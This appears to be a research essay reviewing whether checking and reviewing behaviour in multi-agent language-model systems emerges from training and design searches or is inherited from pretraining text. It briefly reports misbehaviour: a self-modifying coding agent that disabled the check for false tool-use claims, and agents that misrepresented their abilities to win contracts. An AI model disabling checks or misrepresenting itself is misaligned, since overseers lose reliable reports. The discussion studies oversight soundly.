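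This comparison alone proves little because the two models differ in many ways. The researchers got stronger evidence by training Llama, before reinforcement learning, on worked puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. When the examples included backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working, Llama went on to match Qwen. Examples with no reasoning, or with filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so the improvement did not come from extra room to write. Examples with the right habits and wrong answers worked as well as examples with right answers, which suggests that Llama needed the habit rather than the solutions.

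When the examples showed four of the habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking, and the other two faded.

The researchers also changed the general text that Llama was trained on. They collected two sets of mathematical web pages, one rich in these habits and one with almost none, and had another model rewrite both in the same format. Each rewritten set had 8.3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After the same reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the first set did about as well as Qwen, while the one trained on the second improved little. Since the two sets had the same length and format, the habits in the text probably caused the difference.

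*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, which tracked the word "wait", often written by models before they reconsider a step. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models took it up after training on written-out reasoning. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens in a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning examples. It reached about 4.9 after a further stage of pretraining and about 12.4 after reinforcement learning.

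The one exception was a small Qwen3 model, which almost never wrote "wait" at first but ended up writing it 0.29 times per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent, since the developers had added more synthetic and reasoning data late in pretraining. Nobody outside the company can check whether that data included the word.

A habit acquired from text can also disappear. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it used the word about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't use the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for Llama, which kept its backtracking and verification through training, because a model may still check its work after it stops using a particular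 word. Late in its training on Countdown, for example, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and simply tried the next combination. It was arguably still checking, but a word count would have shown a decline. The 17 runs are therefore good evidence about where the wording comes from, and weaker evidence that no new checking appeared.

#### Reports of emergence

Some developers describe their results differently. *SRPO* (2025) reports that the model did little checking early in reinforcement learning and gradually did more, and concludes that the model developed an ability to verify itself. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model for "emergent reasoning from scratch". "From scratch" here means without worked examples of reasoning, but the model had already been pretrained.

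Checking would become more common whether training created it or amplified it, so distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the model checked before training. The best-known claim that training created checking concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which seemed to learn to stop and re-evaluate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model R1-Zero was trained from already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise found self-reflection in a small pretrained Qwen model, though much less often than in a version with further training. Scale could still matter, since the largest models in Kou and colleagues' 18 runs had 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Ring-Zero's size.

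### From checking oneself to checking others

Reinforcement learning may strengthen a habit of reviewing teammates in the same way that it strengthens self-checking, but results on self-checking are imperfect evidence for this. A model can check its own work just by continuing to write, while arranging a review requires it to hand over the work and someone to act on the result.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, connects the two kinds of checking. The researchers tested 40 versions of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same open family, saved at various points in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. They gave each version problems from six task sets, along with faulty reasoning from another source and usually the word "Wait" as a nudge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set, the model reached at least one right answer despite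 the faulty reasoning. When the faulty reasoning was the model's own, it did so in 154 combinations.

Requiring only one right answer is a lenient standard, and the two figures aren't comparable, because the second test used only questions that every saved version of that size had already got wrong. The study does show that models have some ability to correct another source's mistakes before reinforcement learning, and that this ability grows with pretraining. So when a trained coordinator assigns a review, it uses an ability its team already has. Training may still teach the coordinator when a review is worthwhile.

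Language models seem to learn the act of punishing misconduct from human text more reliably than the judgement of whom to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models play a contribution game in which punishment keeps people cooperating, but it did not keep the models cooperating. Among models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more were punished more. Where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, when no agent could have been retaliating for an earlier punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents were prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, they ended up cheating almost universally and punishing those who punished cheats.

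Learning from human text may also limit which kinds of oversight a model proposes. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed what rules their group should have. Across 30 runs they proposed many penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would administer, and never that an agent should pay to punish another. An evolutionary search over rules did arrive at that arrangement. This is the nearest thing here to optimisation finding a form of oversight that the models didn't propose when asked. However, economists have written about costly punishment for decades, and the search used an action that the designers had already built into the contribution game, which let an agent spend 1 token for every 3 it took from another.

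### Telling invention from recall

An experiment on teams could adapt the Countdown researchers' method of training Llama on two different sets of text. Researchers would prepare two versions of a pretraining corpus. One would keep passages in which somebody checks another person's work, such as code reviews, marked homework and audit reports. The other would replace them with text on the same subjects without such checks. Both would keep passages in which people check their own work, since otherwise a model might fail to review a teammate only because it couldn't spot errors. Researchers would train a model on each version, then have copies of each model work in teams under the same reinforcement learning. They would reward only the final answer and leave reviewing out of the prompt.

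The filtering would have to start at the beginning of pretraining, because further training on text can't be relied on to remove a behavior, even though a few million tokens were enough to add one to Llama. That makes the experiment expensive, though an open model family such as OLMo would allow a small version.

The researchers would first need to impose a reviewer on both teams and confirm that this raises the score. If it didn't, training would not reward either team for learning to review, so the absence of reviewing would be uninformative. The researchers would also need several runs with each corpus.

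Planting errors would be the best way to measure checking. Kou and colleagues did this with OLMo-3, giving it the start of a solution either with or without an arithmetic mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with a mistake and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model flagged more errors but also raised more false alarms. The same test works on a teammate's output if researchers count corrections instead of words like "wait". Asking another model to label the transcripts is riskier. When Kou and colleagues tried it, one model judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during training, while human experts' labels for the same sentences showed them becoming more common.

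If reviewing increased only in the team whose corpus included examples of it, that would suggest recall. If it increased equally in both teams, the examples would be unnecessary. A mixed result seems more likely, with the team that lacked the examples learning to review later, perhaps by applying to its teammates what it had read about checking one's own work. To test whether the teams also learn to check for misconduct, the researchers would have to add a teammate whose cheating lowers the team's score and therefore its reward.

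## Coordinator models trained by reinforcement learning

The existing experiments closest to this one train a coordinator and reward it for correct answers. The most detailed account is of Sakana AI's coordinator, which Nielsen and colleagues call the Conductor.

### One step of training

The Conductor began as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its prompt contains a question, instructions, four worked examples and a list of the seven models on its team, which include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The list identifies the models only by number, so the Conductor can't use prior knowledge about them and has to learn each model's strengths from the reward.

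The coordinator replies with three lists, each with one entry per step: the model that will carry out the step, the instruction for that model, and the earlier steps that the model may read. A plan can have up to five steps. For a hard graph problem, one plan used all five: understand the problem, analyse the graph, devise a strategy, write the code, and validate and test it.

Software then runs the steps in order, and the last model's reply becomes the team's answer. A checker in the final step therefore writes the answer itself rather than returning a verdict for another model to act on, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

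Each training step used four questions, with 64 plans per question. Suppose that for one question, 32 plans include a check and 30 of them succeed, while only 18 of the 32 plans without a check succeed. Scoring the 64 plans relative to one another gives each successful plan +0.58 and each failed plan −1.73. Plans with a check then average +0.43 and plans without one average −0.43, so the update makes checks more likely on similar questions. If all 64 plans succeed, the Conductor learns nothing from that question.

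The researchers ran 200 of these steps, or 51,200 plans. The reward included no penalty for extra steps in a plan, so the cost term in the gain formula was zero, and a check produced a gain if it repaired more answers than it spoiled.

### How often the Conductor checks

The paper does not report what share of plans included a check at any point in training. Its curves show the score, the choice of models and the number of steps. Nielsen and colleagues write that the Conductor "often" used verification on coding problems, but the only evidence they give is a set of examples. Apart from a pair of plans that contrasts early and late training, the paper shows twelve plans by the 7B model, six of which include a check. The researchers chose the twelve to illustrate different strategies, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often the model planned checks. One of the six, on a question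 about intestinal muscle in mice, is nearly identical to a worked example in the Conductor's prompt.

The number of steps in a plan is the closest thing to a measure of checking. Plans averaged three steps, typically with one or two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and three or four on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The best single model got 91.5% right on MMLU and only 57.5% on LiveCodeBench, so the gain formula would predict this difference if some of the extra steps were checks. But many of the extra steps were for planning.

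The advantage of using a team also shrank when its members got better. During training, the researchers limited how much each model could reason and write. Under those limits, the Conductor scored 64.3 on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 alone scored 57.5. Without them, the scores were 83.9 and 82.9. This fits the prediction that better workers weaken the incentive to check, although the scores measure whole plans rather than checking alone, and there is less room for improvement near the top of a benchmark.

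### What training added

The Conductor belongs in the "offered" category because its worked examples already contain checks. Those examples are plans that the Conductor wrote in earlier "coldstart" training runs. If the prompts in those runs had no examples, the checks first appeared with less help than the final model had, but the paper doesn't describe those prompts.

Training apparently wasn't needed to produce this habit, since GPT-5 also assigned final checkers when given the same job without training for it. But it chose them badly. It would ask a much weaker open model to check the answer last, which often ruined the formatting. With all seven models available, GPT-5 scored 50.9 on LiveCodeBench as coordinator, compared with 82.9 when working alone. Limiting it to the three strongest models raised its score to 67.4.

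The trained Conductor seems to have learned which checker suits which task. The formatting problem described earlier came from BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. On several BigCodeBench problems, the Conductor succeeded by using a smaller open model as the final checker instead of GPT-5. So a weak model that is a harmful checker on one benchmark can be useful on another, and a coordinator may need feedback from the tasks themselves to learn where it helps.

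The researchers also retrained the Conductor with parts of the set-up missing:

| Version | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Conductor | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |
| No worked examples | 82.0 | 92.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| No custom instructions | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |

(MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and RLPR of general reasoning questions.)

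The paper reports only scores for the version of the Conductor without worked examples. Counting the checks in that version's plans would show whether it still learned to check without being shown how. This could settle much of the question about emergence, although the instructions would still mention refining.

In the version without custom instructions, every model received the same request to solve the user's question, so the Conductor could not tell any model to verify anything. A later model could still read an earlier answer and disagree with it. This version lost 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, where the standard error was about 2, and less than one point on each of the other three benchmarks. The loss on LiveCodeBench may come from the missing checks, the missing planning instructions, or both.

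In the paper's MMLU tests, a majority vote over five independent answers from Gemini scored 91.6. The Conductor scored 93.1 with less than half as many tokens, so this advantage didn't come from generating more text. It may have come from choosing the right model for each question rather than from checking answers.

Nielsen and colleagues repeated their evaluations up to 16 times, but they don't say how many times they trained each version. They did train a smaller Conductor, with 3B parameters, from the same model family. The one plan the paper prints from it contains two checks, which suggests that adding checks doesn't depend on using the larger model. The plan also included an instruction for the first model to give only its final answer, so the checker had no reasoning to examine.

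#### New tasks and new teams

On three benchmarks that were not part of its training, the Conductor scored higher than any model on its team. It got 93.3 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 90.8 for GPT-5, a difference of less than one of the competition's 30 questions. Its lead was 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 0.35 points on BigCodeBench.

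The researchers then trained the Conductor further on random subsets of its team. Afterwards, using only the open models, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the token limits. All of these models were in the original team, however, so the experiment shows that the Conductor can adapt to a smaller team but doesn't test whether it can judge when an unfamiliar model needs checking.

In another variant, the Conductor itself checks the answer that its first plan produced, then either accepts it or writes a new plan. The prompt for this variant mentions answers "in need of verification". The second round raised the score on BigCodeBench from 37.8 to 40.0 (about three more problems solved out of 148) and on GPQA Diamond from 81.3 to 82.3. It made no difference on AIME.

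In one transcript of this variant, the Conductor approves an answer as correct and efficient. As printed, the question is whether the letters a and b are next to each other in a string, but the code counts the ways to turn one string into another. The mismatch may be an editing slip, since another example in the paper also pairs a question with a plan for a different problem. If it isn't, the Conductor approved an answer to the wrong question.

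### Choosing a verifier from a menu

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another coordinator from the same company, which can't invent roles. It has three to choose from: a thinker that plans, a worker that carries out the task, and a verifier that replies "accept" or "revise" and can add a diagnosis. At each turn the coordinator picks one of seven models and assigns it a role. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. The verifier is also "offered", but more explicitly than the Conductor's checker, because the designers wrote its prompt as well as naming its role.

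TRINITY's coordinator is a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A small added layer converts the model's internal state into scores for the seven models and three roles, and the system ignores the text the coordinator writes. Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters, using an evolutionary method instead of reinforcement learning. Each round, the method tests about 32 slightly altered versions of the coordinator 16 times each and combines the better ones into the starting point for the next round. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

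The paper shows how often the coordinator chose each model, by task and over the course of training, but not how often it assigned each role. Its only example of the verifier is a depreciation problem in which a thinker, a worker and a verifier take one turn each. Even a count of verifier turns could mislead, because a verifier's approval is the only way to finish early, and a coordinator might call the verifier mainly to stop further turns from spoiling a good answer.

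Xu and colleagues didn't remove the verifier on its own, but two other tests give a rough idea of what it contributes. Removing the thinker lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 70.4 to 68.7, and removing all the roles lowered it to 67.0. Only the version without the thinker still had the verifier, and it scored 1.7 points higher. On MATH500 the gap was 4.2 points, or about four of the 100 test questions, but on LiveCodeBench the version with no roles did slightly better. This estimate is loose because removing the roles also changes the prompts and the way the process ends.

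The choice of training method mattered more than any of the roles. With the same roles, the same reward and a similar budget, REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 25.3 on LiveCodeBench, while the evolutionary method scored 61.5. Under REINFORCE, the coordinator kept choosing among the models almost evenly, as if it had learned very little. Random search scored 37.4 and often overused a single model or role. A reward that makes checking worthwhile is therefore not enough to produce checking, because the training method must also be able to find that behavior.

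Puppeteer, from Tsinghua University and the open-source group OpenBMB, has a similar design. According to Zhang, a trained orchestrator decides which of several agents acts next, while the agents' weights stay fixed. If one of those agents is a reviewer, the checking is again "offered". Zhang says in one place that the reward depends only on the team's result, but elsewhere lists Puppeteer among systems that reward orchestration, for example with bonuses for speed. This discrepancy would matter to any claim that Puppeteer's behaviour was emergent.

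### Collapse onto a single model

Zhang lists the overuse of one team member as a recurring failure in this kind of training, and found no general remedy for it. A small difference in accuracy can cause it. If model A solves 70% of problems and model B solves 65%, then in the simple model of training described earlier, the probability of choosing A would keep rising toward 100%, even if B could solve many of the problems that A gets wrong. To avoid this, the coordinator has to learn to recognise the problems that suit B, or to have B review A's answers, before it stops trying B.

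The Conductor partly collapsed, with both sizes settling on the same three of the seven models and rarely using the rest. An experiment in which GPT-5 filled every position shows how much a complete collapse might reduce performance. Over three benchmarks, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6, a team made up only of GPT-5 averaged 69.8, and the full team averaged 72.9, so using the same model throughout removed nearly three-quarters of the gain. Some of that loss comes from having no better model to give the answer, but it also suggests that GPT-5 was of limited use for checking its own work.

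### Members that stop contributing

In the Conductor, TRINITY and Puppeteer, only the coordinator learns. Zhang describes this arrangement as the most common and the one that needs the fewest resources. It also makes the coordinator's task easier, because the other team members can't learn to leave the work to others or to fool a weak checker. These systems check only for errors, and the coordinators never train against a worker with interests of its own.

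When the members train too, a shared reward can lead one of them to contribute nothing. In the earlier example, a worker alone gets 60% of answers right and a review raises that to 69%. A reviewer that approves everything would still earn the full reward on 60% of tasks.

SHARP, one of the remedies Zhang describes, uses Shapley values. A member's Shapley value is how much it raises the team's score when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Here the checker adds 0.09 if it joins after the worker and nothing if it joins first, so its value is 0.045. The worker's is 0.645. A checker that approves everything has a value of zero, so this reward would distinguish it from a useful one. But the number of combinations grows so fast with team size that Zhang considers the method impractical for very large teams. SHARP also rewards the checker for its own contribution,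 so any checking that resulted would no longer be emergent in the full sense.

### Swarms trained for speed

The largest of these systems is the agent swarm of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can create up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined sub-agents or workflow. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the swarm finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

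The training reward had three parts: one for the result, one for working in parallel, and one for sub-agents that finish their tasks. The third part discourages the orchestrator from creating useless sub-agents just to earn the bonus for parallel work. Zhang warns that when such bonuses fade to zero, as the second and third parts did in Moonshot's training, an orchestrator may stop creating sub-agents, leaving no other agent to do any checking.

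None of the three parts rewards checking directly, and according to Kimi's announcement, no reviewer is predefined. If sub-agents in the swarm do review one another's work, that would be a better candidate for emergence than anything in the Conductor or TRINITY. Zhang gives figures for the swarm's size and number of steps, but none for reviews. Useful reviews would also be hard to reinforce in such long runs. Zhang points out that one critical message can turn a 1,500-step failure into a success, but a reward spread evenly over the run gives that message no more credit than routine ones.

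A reward for speed may also affect what kind of checking appears. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that direct swarms, measures speed-up by dividing the time the work would take sequentially by the time it actually takes. If ten sub-agents work in parallel for ten minutes each, the speed-up is 10. Adding a single reviewer that then spends ten minutes reading everything lowers the speed-up to 110/20, or 5.5. Adding ten parallel reviewers that each spend one minute on one sub-agent's work keeps it at 110/11, or 10. The total reviewing time is the same, but the reward would favour the ten separate reviews over the single review, which is more likely to catch contradictions between sub-agents.

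Kimi K2.5's results on *SwarmBench* also show that more of a behaviour does not always bring more benefit. It ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A coordinator could likewise add many reviews without correcting many errors.

### How common learned checking is

Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, is the obvious source for estimating how often training produces supervision. Of its 84 entries, 33 have no reward category. The rest include 15 that mix several kinds of reward, 10 that use only a shared reward for the team's result, 7 that reward orchestration and 6 that use a verifier. The ten with only a shared reward are the best candidates for emergent checking, because they don't reward checking specifically. The "verifier" category means that a verifier supplies the reward, not that the agents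 learn to verify.

The survey also includes teams that have checking roles from the start. One, MALT, trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner, each with its own reward for good intermediate work, and its developers reported a 14% improvement over a single agent. This is evidence that a team can benefit from a trained checker, but MALT's designers specified the checking role and rewarded it.

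Zhang chose the survey's entries by hand and warns against treating the counts as rates for the whole field. The survey also has no separate category for checking other agents' work. It sorts an orchestrator's decisions into when to create an agent, which agent to give work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. A review could fall under almost any of these, so finding out how many trained coordinators learned to check work would require going back to their plans and counting.

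## Automated searches over agent designs

A design search can also add a checker to a team of models without anyone training the models or their coordinator. In each round, a language model reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, then writes a new design. Software runs the new design on benchmark questions and adds it to the archive with its score, for use in the next round. Because the designs are code, anyone can read exactly what a checker in one of them does, which nobody can do with a trained coordinator's weights.

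### Critics borrowed from the starting designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced an early search of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the designs and the weaker GPT-3.5 carried them out, for 25 or 30 rounds per benchmark. GPT-4 was prompted to aim for high scores and for "interestingly new" designs. Low-scoring designs stayed in the archive because their ideas might be useful in later ones.

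The search on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, produced a "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent". Four copies of GPT-3.5, labelled as experts in physics, chemistry, biology and general science, each answer the question. Critics with the same labels then review the answers, three to each. Each expert revises its answer using the reviews, and a last call produces the final answer from the four revised ones, for a total of 21 calls per question.

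In the code, each expert's answer goes to every critic except the one for the same subject, so the physics critic never reviews the physics answer. Critics can mark an answer as correct, but the program ignores the mark and sends every answer back for revision, even if all three critics approve it. This gives the team extra chances to spoil a right answer.

The "Verified Multimodal Agent", from the search on mathematics problems, checks its description of the problem but not its answer. One call describes the problem in a visual form, a second verifies and rewrites that description, and a third uses the rewritten description to solve the problem.

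The Peer Review Agent's checking was "offered", in the terms used earlier, because Hu and colleagues had put critique into the archive before the search began. One starting design, Self-Refine, has a critic review an answer up to five times, and another, LLM Debate, has experts in different subjects argue. The Peer Review Agent's instruction to its critics is nearly word for word the same as Self-Refine's, and its instruction for revising is identical. The search's contribution was to have experts in different subjects review one another.

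The starting designs also allow a simple test of what a critic adds, because Self-Refine is step-by-step reasoning with a critic attached:

| Benchmark | Reasoning alone | With a critic | Best design found | Best found without starting designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 28.0 | 27.5 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge | 65.4 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
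| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The critic clearly hurt reading comprehension, and the other three differences are within the margin of error. The search found much better designs for reading and mathematics, but Hu and colleagues did not remove the critics from any of them, and they give no separate scores for the two agents described above. For science, the search scored each design on only 32 questions, so each question is worth about three points and a critic that adds two or three would be hard to detect.

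The searches in the last column are more relevant to emergence because they began with an empty archive. The paper doesn't report whether the resulting designs contained critics. Even in these searches, the prompt instructed GPT-4 to draw on the research literature about agents, which includes many examples of critics.

### A critic whose comments arrive scrambled

A design can contain elaborate reviews that do very little. On ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, the best design has GPT-3.5 write five candidate programs. It then collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and from experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity, although the score depends on none of these. To avoid repetition, the code splits all the comments into words, discards duplicates and passes the remaining words, in arbitrary order, to the model that revises the program.

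The same design also runs each program on the puzzle's worked examples, drops those that solve none of them and ranks the rest by how many they solve. These tests are probably the check that matters, so the number of reviewers in the design is not good evidence that the search discovered the value of expert review. The code suggests that it discovered the value of running tests.

The design was also less useful with other models. With GPT-3.5 it scored 13.7, against 6.7 for Self-Refine. With Claude Sonnet it scored 38.7, against 39.3 for Self-Refine, while a discovered design with simpler feedback and more revision reached 48.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed complicated feedback because it was worse at evaluating and refining answers. Self-Refine's advantage over plain reasoning grew from 0.7 points with GPT-3.5 to 14 with Claude Sonnet. A better model is better at finding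 errors as well as at solving puzzles, and plain reasoning with Claude Sonnet still failed on about three-quarters of the puzzles, which left many errors to fix.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed too. The three best mathematics designs, which don't include the Verified Multimodal Agent, scored between 64.5 and 69.5 on another set of mathematics problems, where the best hand-made design scored 43.6. They also beat the hand-made designs on reading, but on the science questions they scored between 28.6 and 29.9, about the same as plain reasoning.

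### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A search that starts without a critic is better evidence. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the search picks an agent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The search tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, then on a longer set if it does well, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

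After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a set of real open-source software problems from SWE-bench. A separate search raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes.

The agents acquired several checking steps. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, lists a step that validates a proposed code change before the agent submits it. The best agents also learned to attempt a task several times and have another model evaluate the attempts and choose one. The paper's abstract also mentions "peer-review mechanisms".

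The second of these is a limited form of oversight in the sense used here, since the judge picks a winner but doesn't explain or repair anything. A judge can raise the score by picking a successful attempt when there is one. If an agent solves 40% of tasks and its attempts are independent, three attempts include at least one success 78% of the time. Picking one at random would still succeed only 40% of the time, so any gain from the extra attempts has to come from the judge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test the final agent without its judge, so the size of that gain is unknown.

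This is a stronger case of emergence than the Peer Review Agent because the starting agent had no reviewer and the score counted only solved tasks. But as with Claude's "Disciplinarian", the idea of a judge may have come from the model's training text, so the search may have selected it without inventing it.

The improved agent did well in some new settings and not others. On SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot search gained only about one point over its starting agent when Claude models replaced the model used in the search. These figures measure whole agents, which also had better editing tools, so they don't show whether the checking steps helped.

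In a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one descendant raised its score by disabling the check for such claims. A search that keeps whatever scores better favors removing a check just as it favors removing any other code that lowers the score. Sakana AI reports that the researchers caught this because the archive records every change.

### Searches that also change the checker

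Later systems built on this one. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly on how well its descendants perform. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators as well as the agents. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents that work as preliminary.

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed outside feedback as well. The designers specify a worker and a checker, but the instructions for both can change during a task. The checker uses tools to inspect the worker's output, for example by opening a spreadsheet and reading its cells. An editor then uses the findings to propose changes to the worker, the checker or both. After three rounds of two attempts each, the system submits the attempt it rates highest and resets for the next task.

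The researchers scored the system on office tasks across several business applications (AutomationBench), customer service at a bank (τ³ Banking) and professional documents (GDPval). With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in every role, the average scores over three runs were:

| Version | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial checker | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
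| Red Queen method, adapted to work without outside feedback | 33.7 | 41.2 | 80.1 |
| Worker changes, checker fixed | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| Worker and checker both change | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Benchmark scores guide the search | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Letting the checker change added 1.3 to 2.4 points over a fixed checker across all three benchmarks, but this gain is about the size of the variation between runs. A fixed checker already produced most of the improvement over a single attempt.

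A second test isolates the checker better. The researchers gave three checkers the same six finished attempts at each AutomationBench task and asked each checker to choose one. The initial checker's choices passed 31.2% of the time, the adapted Red Queen checker's 33.4% and the final *Verify by Doing* checker's 35.8%. The difference therefore comes entirely from better checking.

One of the paper's case studies shows how a checker can miss a fault when it is fixed or when its update is rejected. A worker agent had to email people after a webinar, update customer records and mention in its final reply only the people it had acted on. With a fixed checker, the worker did the main tasks, but its reply also named people it had not acted on, which the checker didn't look for. The Red Queen method tested a change to its checker that would have excused a deleted test record. It rejected the change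 for lack of evidence but still missed the same fault with its old checker, since testing an update doesn't produce a better one. In *Verify by Doing*, the first checker also missed the fault and accepted the worker's untested claim that the customer-record service was unavailable. A revised checker then examined the saved records and the wording of the reply, and the worker's next attempt passed.

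### What keeps the checker honest

A checker that can rewrite its own standards might lower them. *Verify by Doing* provides some protection against this. The task's requirements and the rules for accepting changes are fixed. A new checker can replace the current one only if both inspect the same attempts and a reviewer twice finds the new checker's report better supported by evidence, with the order of the reports reversed the second time. Because the reviewer judges the evidence, approving more work doesn't by itself help a new checker replace the current one.

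This protection has an obvious gap because the same model serves as the worker, the checker and the reviewer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that all three may misread the evidence in the same way. In one case, the checker mistook the time a file was saved for the date of a business report. It put all six invoices in the wrong category and replaced a passing attempt with a failing one.

The rules for changing the worker are strict but imperfect. On AutomationBench, the system rejected 374 of the 419 changes that had made the output worse. The other 45 were among the 201 accepted changes with a measurable effect. The system also rejected another 523 changes, which were some mixture of improvements, ties and invalid trials, so it is unclear how many improvements it rejected.

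*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to want outside feedback. In its model, a population divides itself between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in each generation. The population grows fastest when the share choosing an action equals the probability that it succeeds. Suppose that 40% choose an action that succeeds 60% of the time. By the paper's formula, growth per generation is then 0.081 below its maximum (measured as a logarithm). If a faulty evaluator scores 30% as the ideal, a search guided by it will move the share toward 30%, where the shortfall is 0.192. Trying more variants in each generation only speeds up this move, while the evaluator's scores steadily improve.

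In the model, the population eventually recovers because some members kept the right behaviour and actual outcomes favour them. Lo and Zhao prove that this correction can be very slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. *Verify by Doing* uses some evidence from the world, since its checker inspects real files and records. But it has no external check on whether it has interpreted the task correctly, and it scored 5.6 points lower on AutomationBench than the search guided by benchmark scores.

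### Selection against checking

The same kind of search can make agents either more or less careful. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts. The agents had no information about the payment rules and received no feedback.

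In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Late prompts there included "Double-check your calculations", and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, agents weren't penalized for mistakes but paid one unit per token of output, so an agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round. One late prompt there included "Silence is mandatory". Output fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

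In the second market, the grader detects no errors and every check carries a charge. Under these conditions, the formula for the net gain from a checker predicts that checking will disappear, and in this experiment careful working did. But the agents never saw one another's work, so this is evidence about self-checking. The agents gave poor answers but deceived nobody. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a closer example of misconduct, a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which agents that rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities in order to win contracts.

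In the study's control, agents disappeared at random, yet accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a language model asked to reword a prompt may add careful habits on its own. Some of the gain in the first market may have come from this tendency, while the fall in the second market happened despite it.

### How often checking recurs

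None of these studies reports how often independent searches produce a checker. Hu and colleagues print three example agents from their science and mathematics searches, two with a checking step and one without, but they chose the examples to illustrate what the search can produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The paper describes this as consistent but doesn't report whether all three runs acquired a judge. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times and quote selected prompts without counting how many call for checking. *Verify by Doing* can't show how often searches produce a checker, because every run starts with one.

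A count alone wouldn't show whether selection was responsible, since a language model might add reviewers to any design it rewrites. A random control like the one in the market study would help. Researchers could rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine with parents picked at random and without showing the agents their test results, then compare how many descendants have a judge with the number in the original run. A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so repeating it enough times to be convincing would be slow, but the searches by Hu and colleagues cost only $300 to $500 each.

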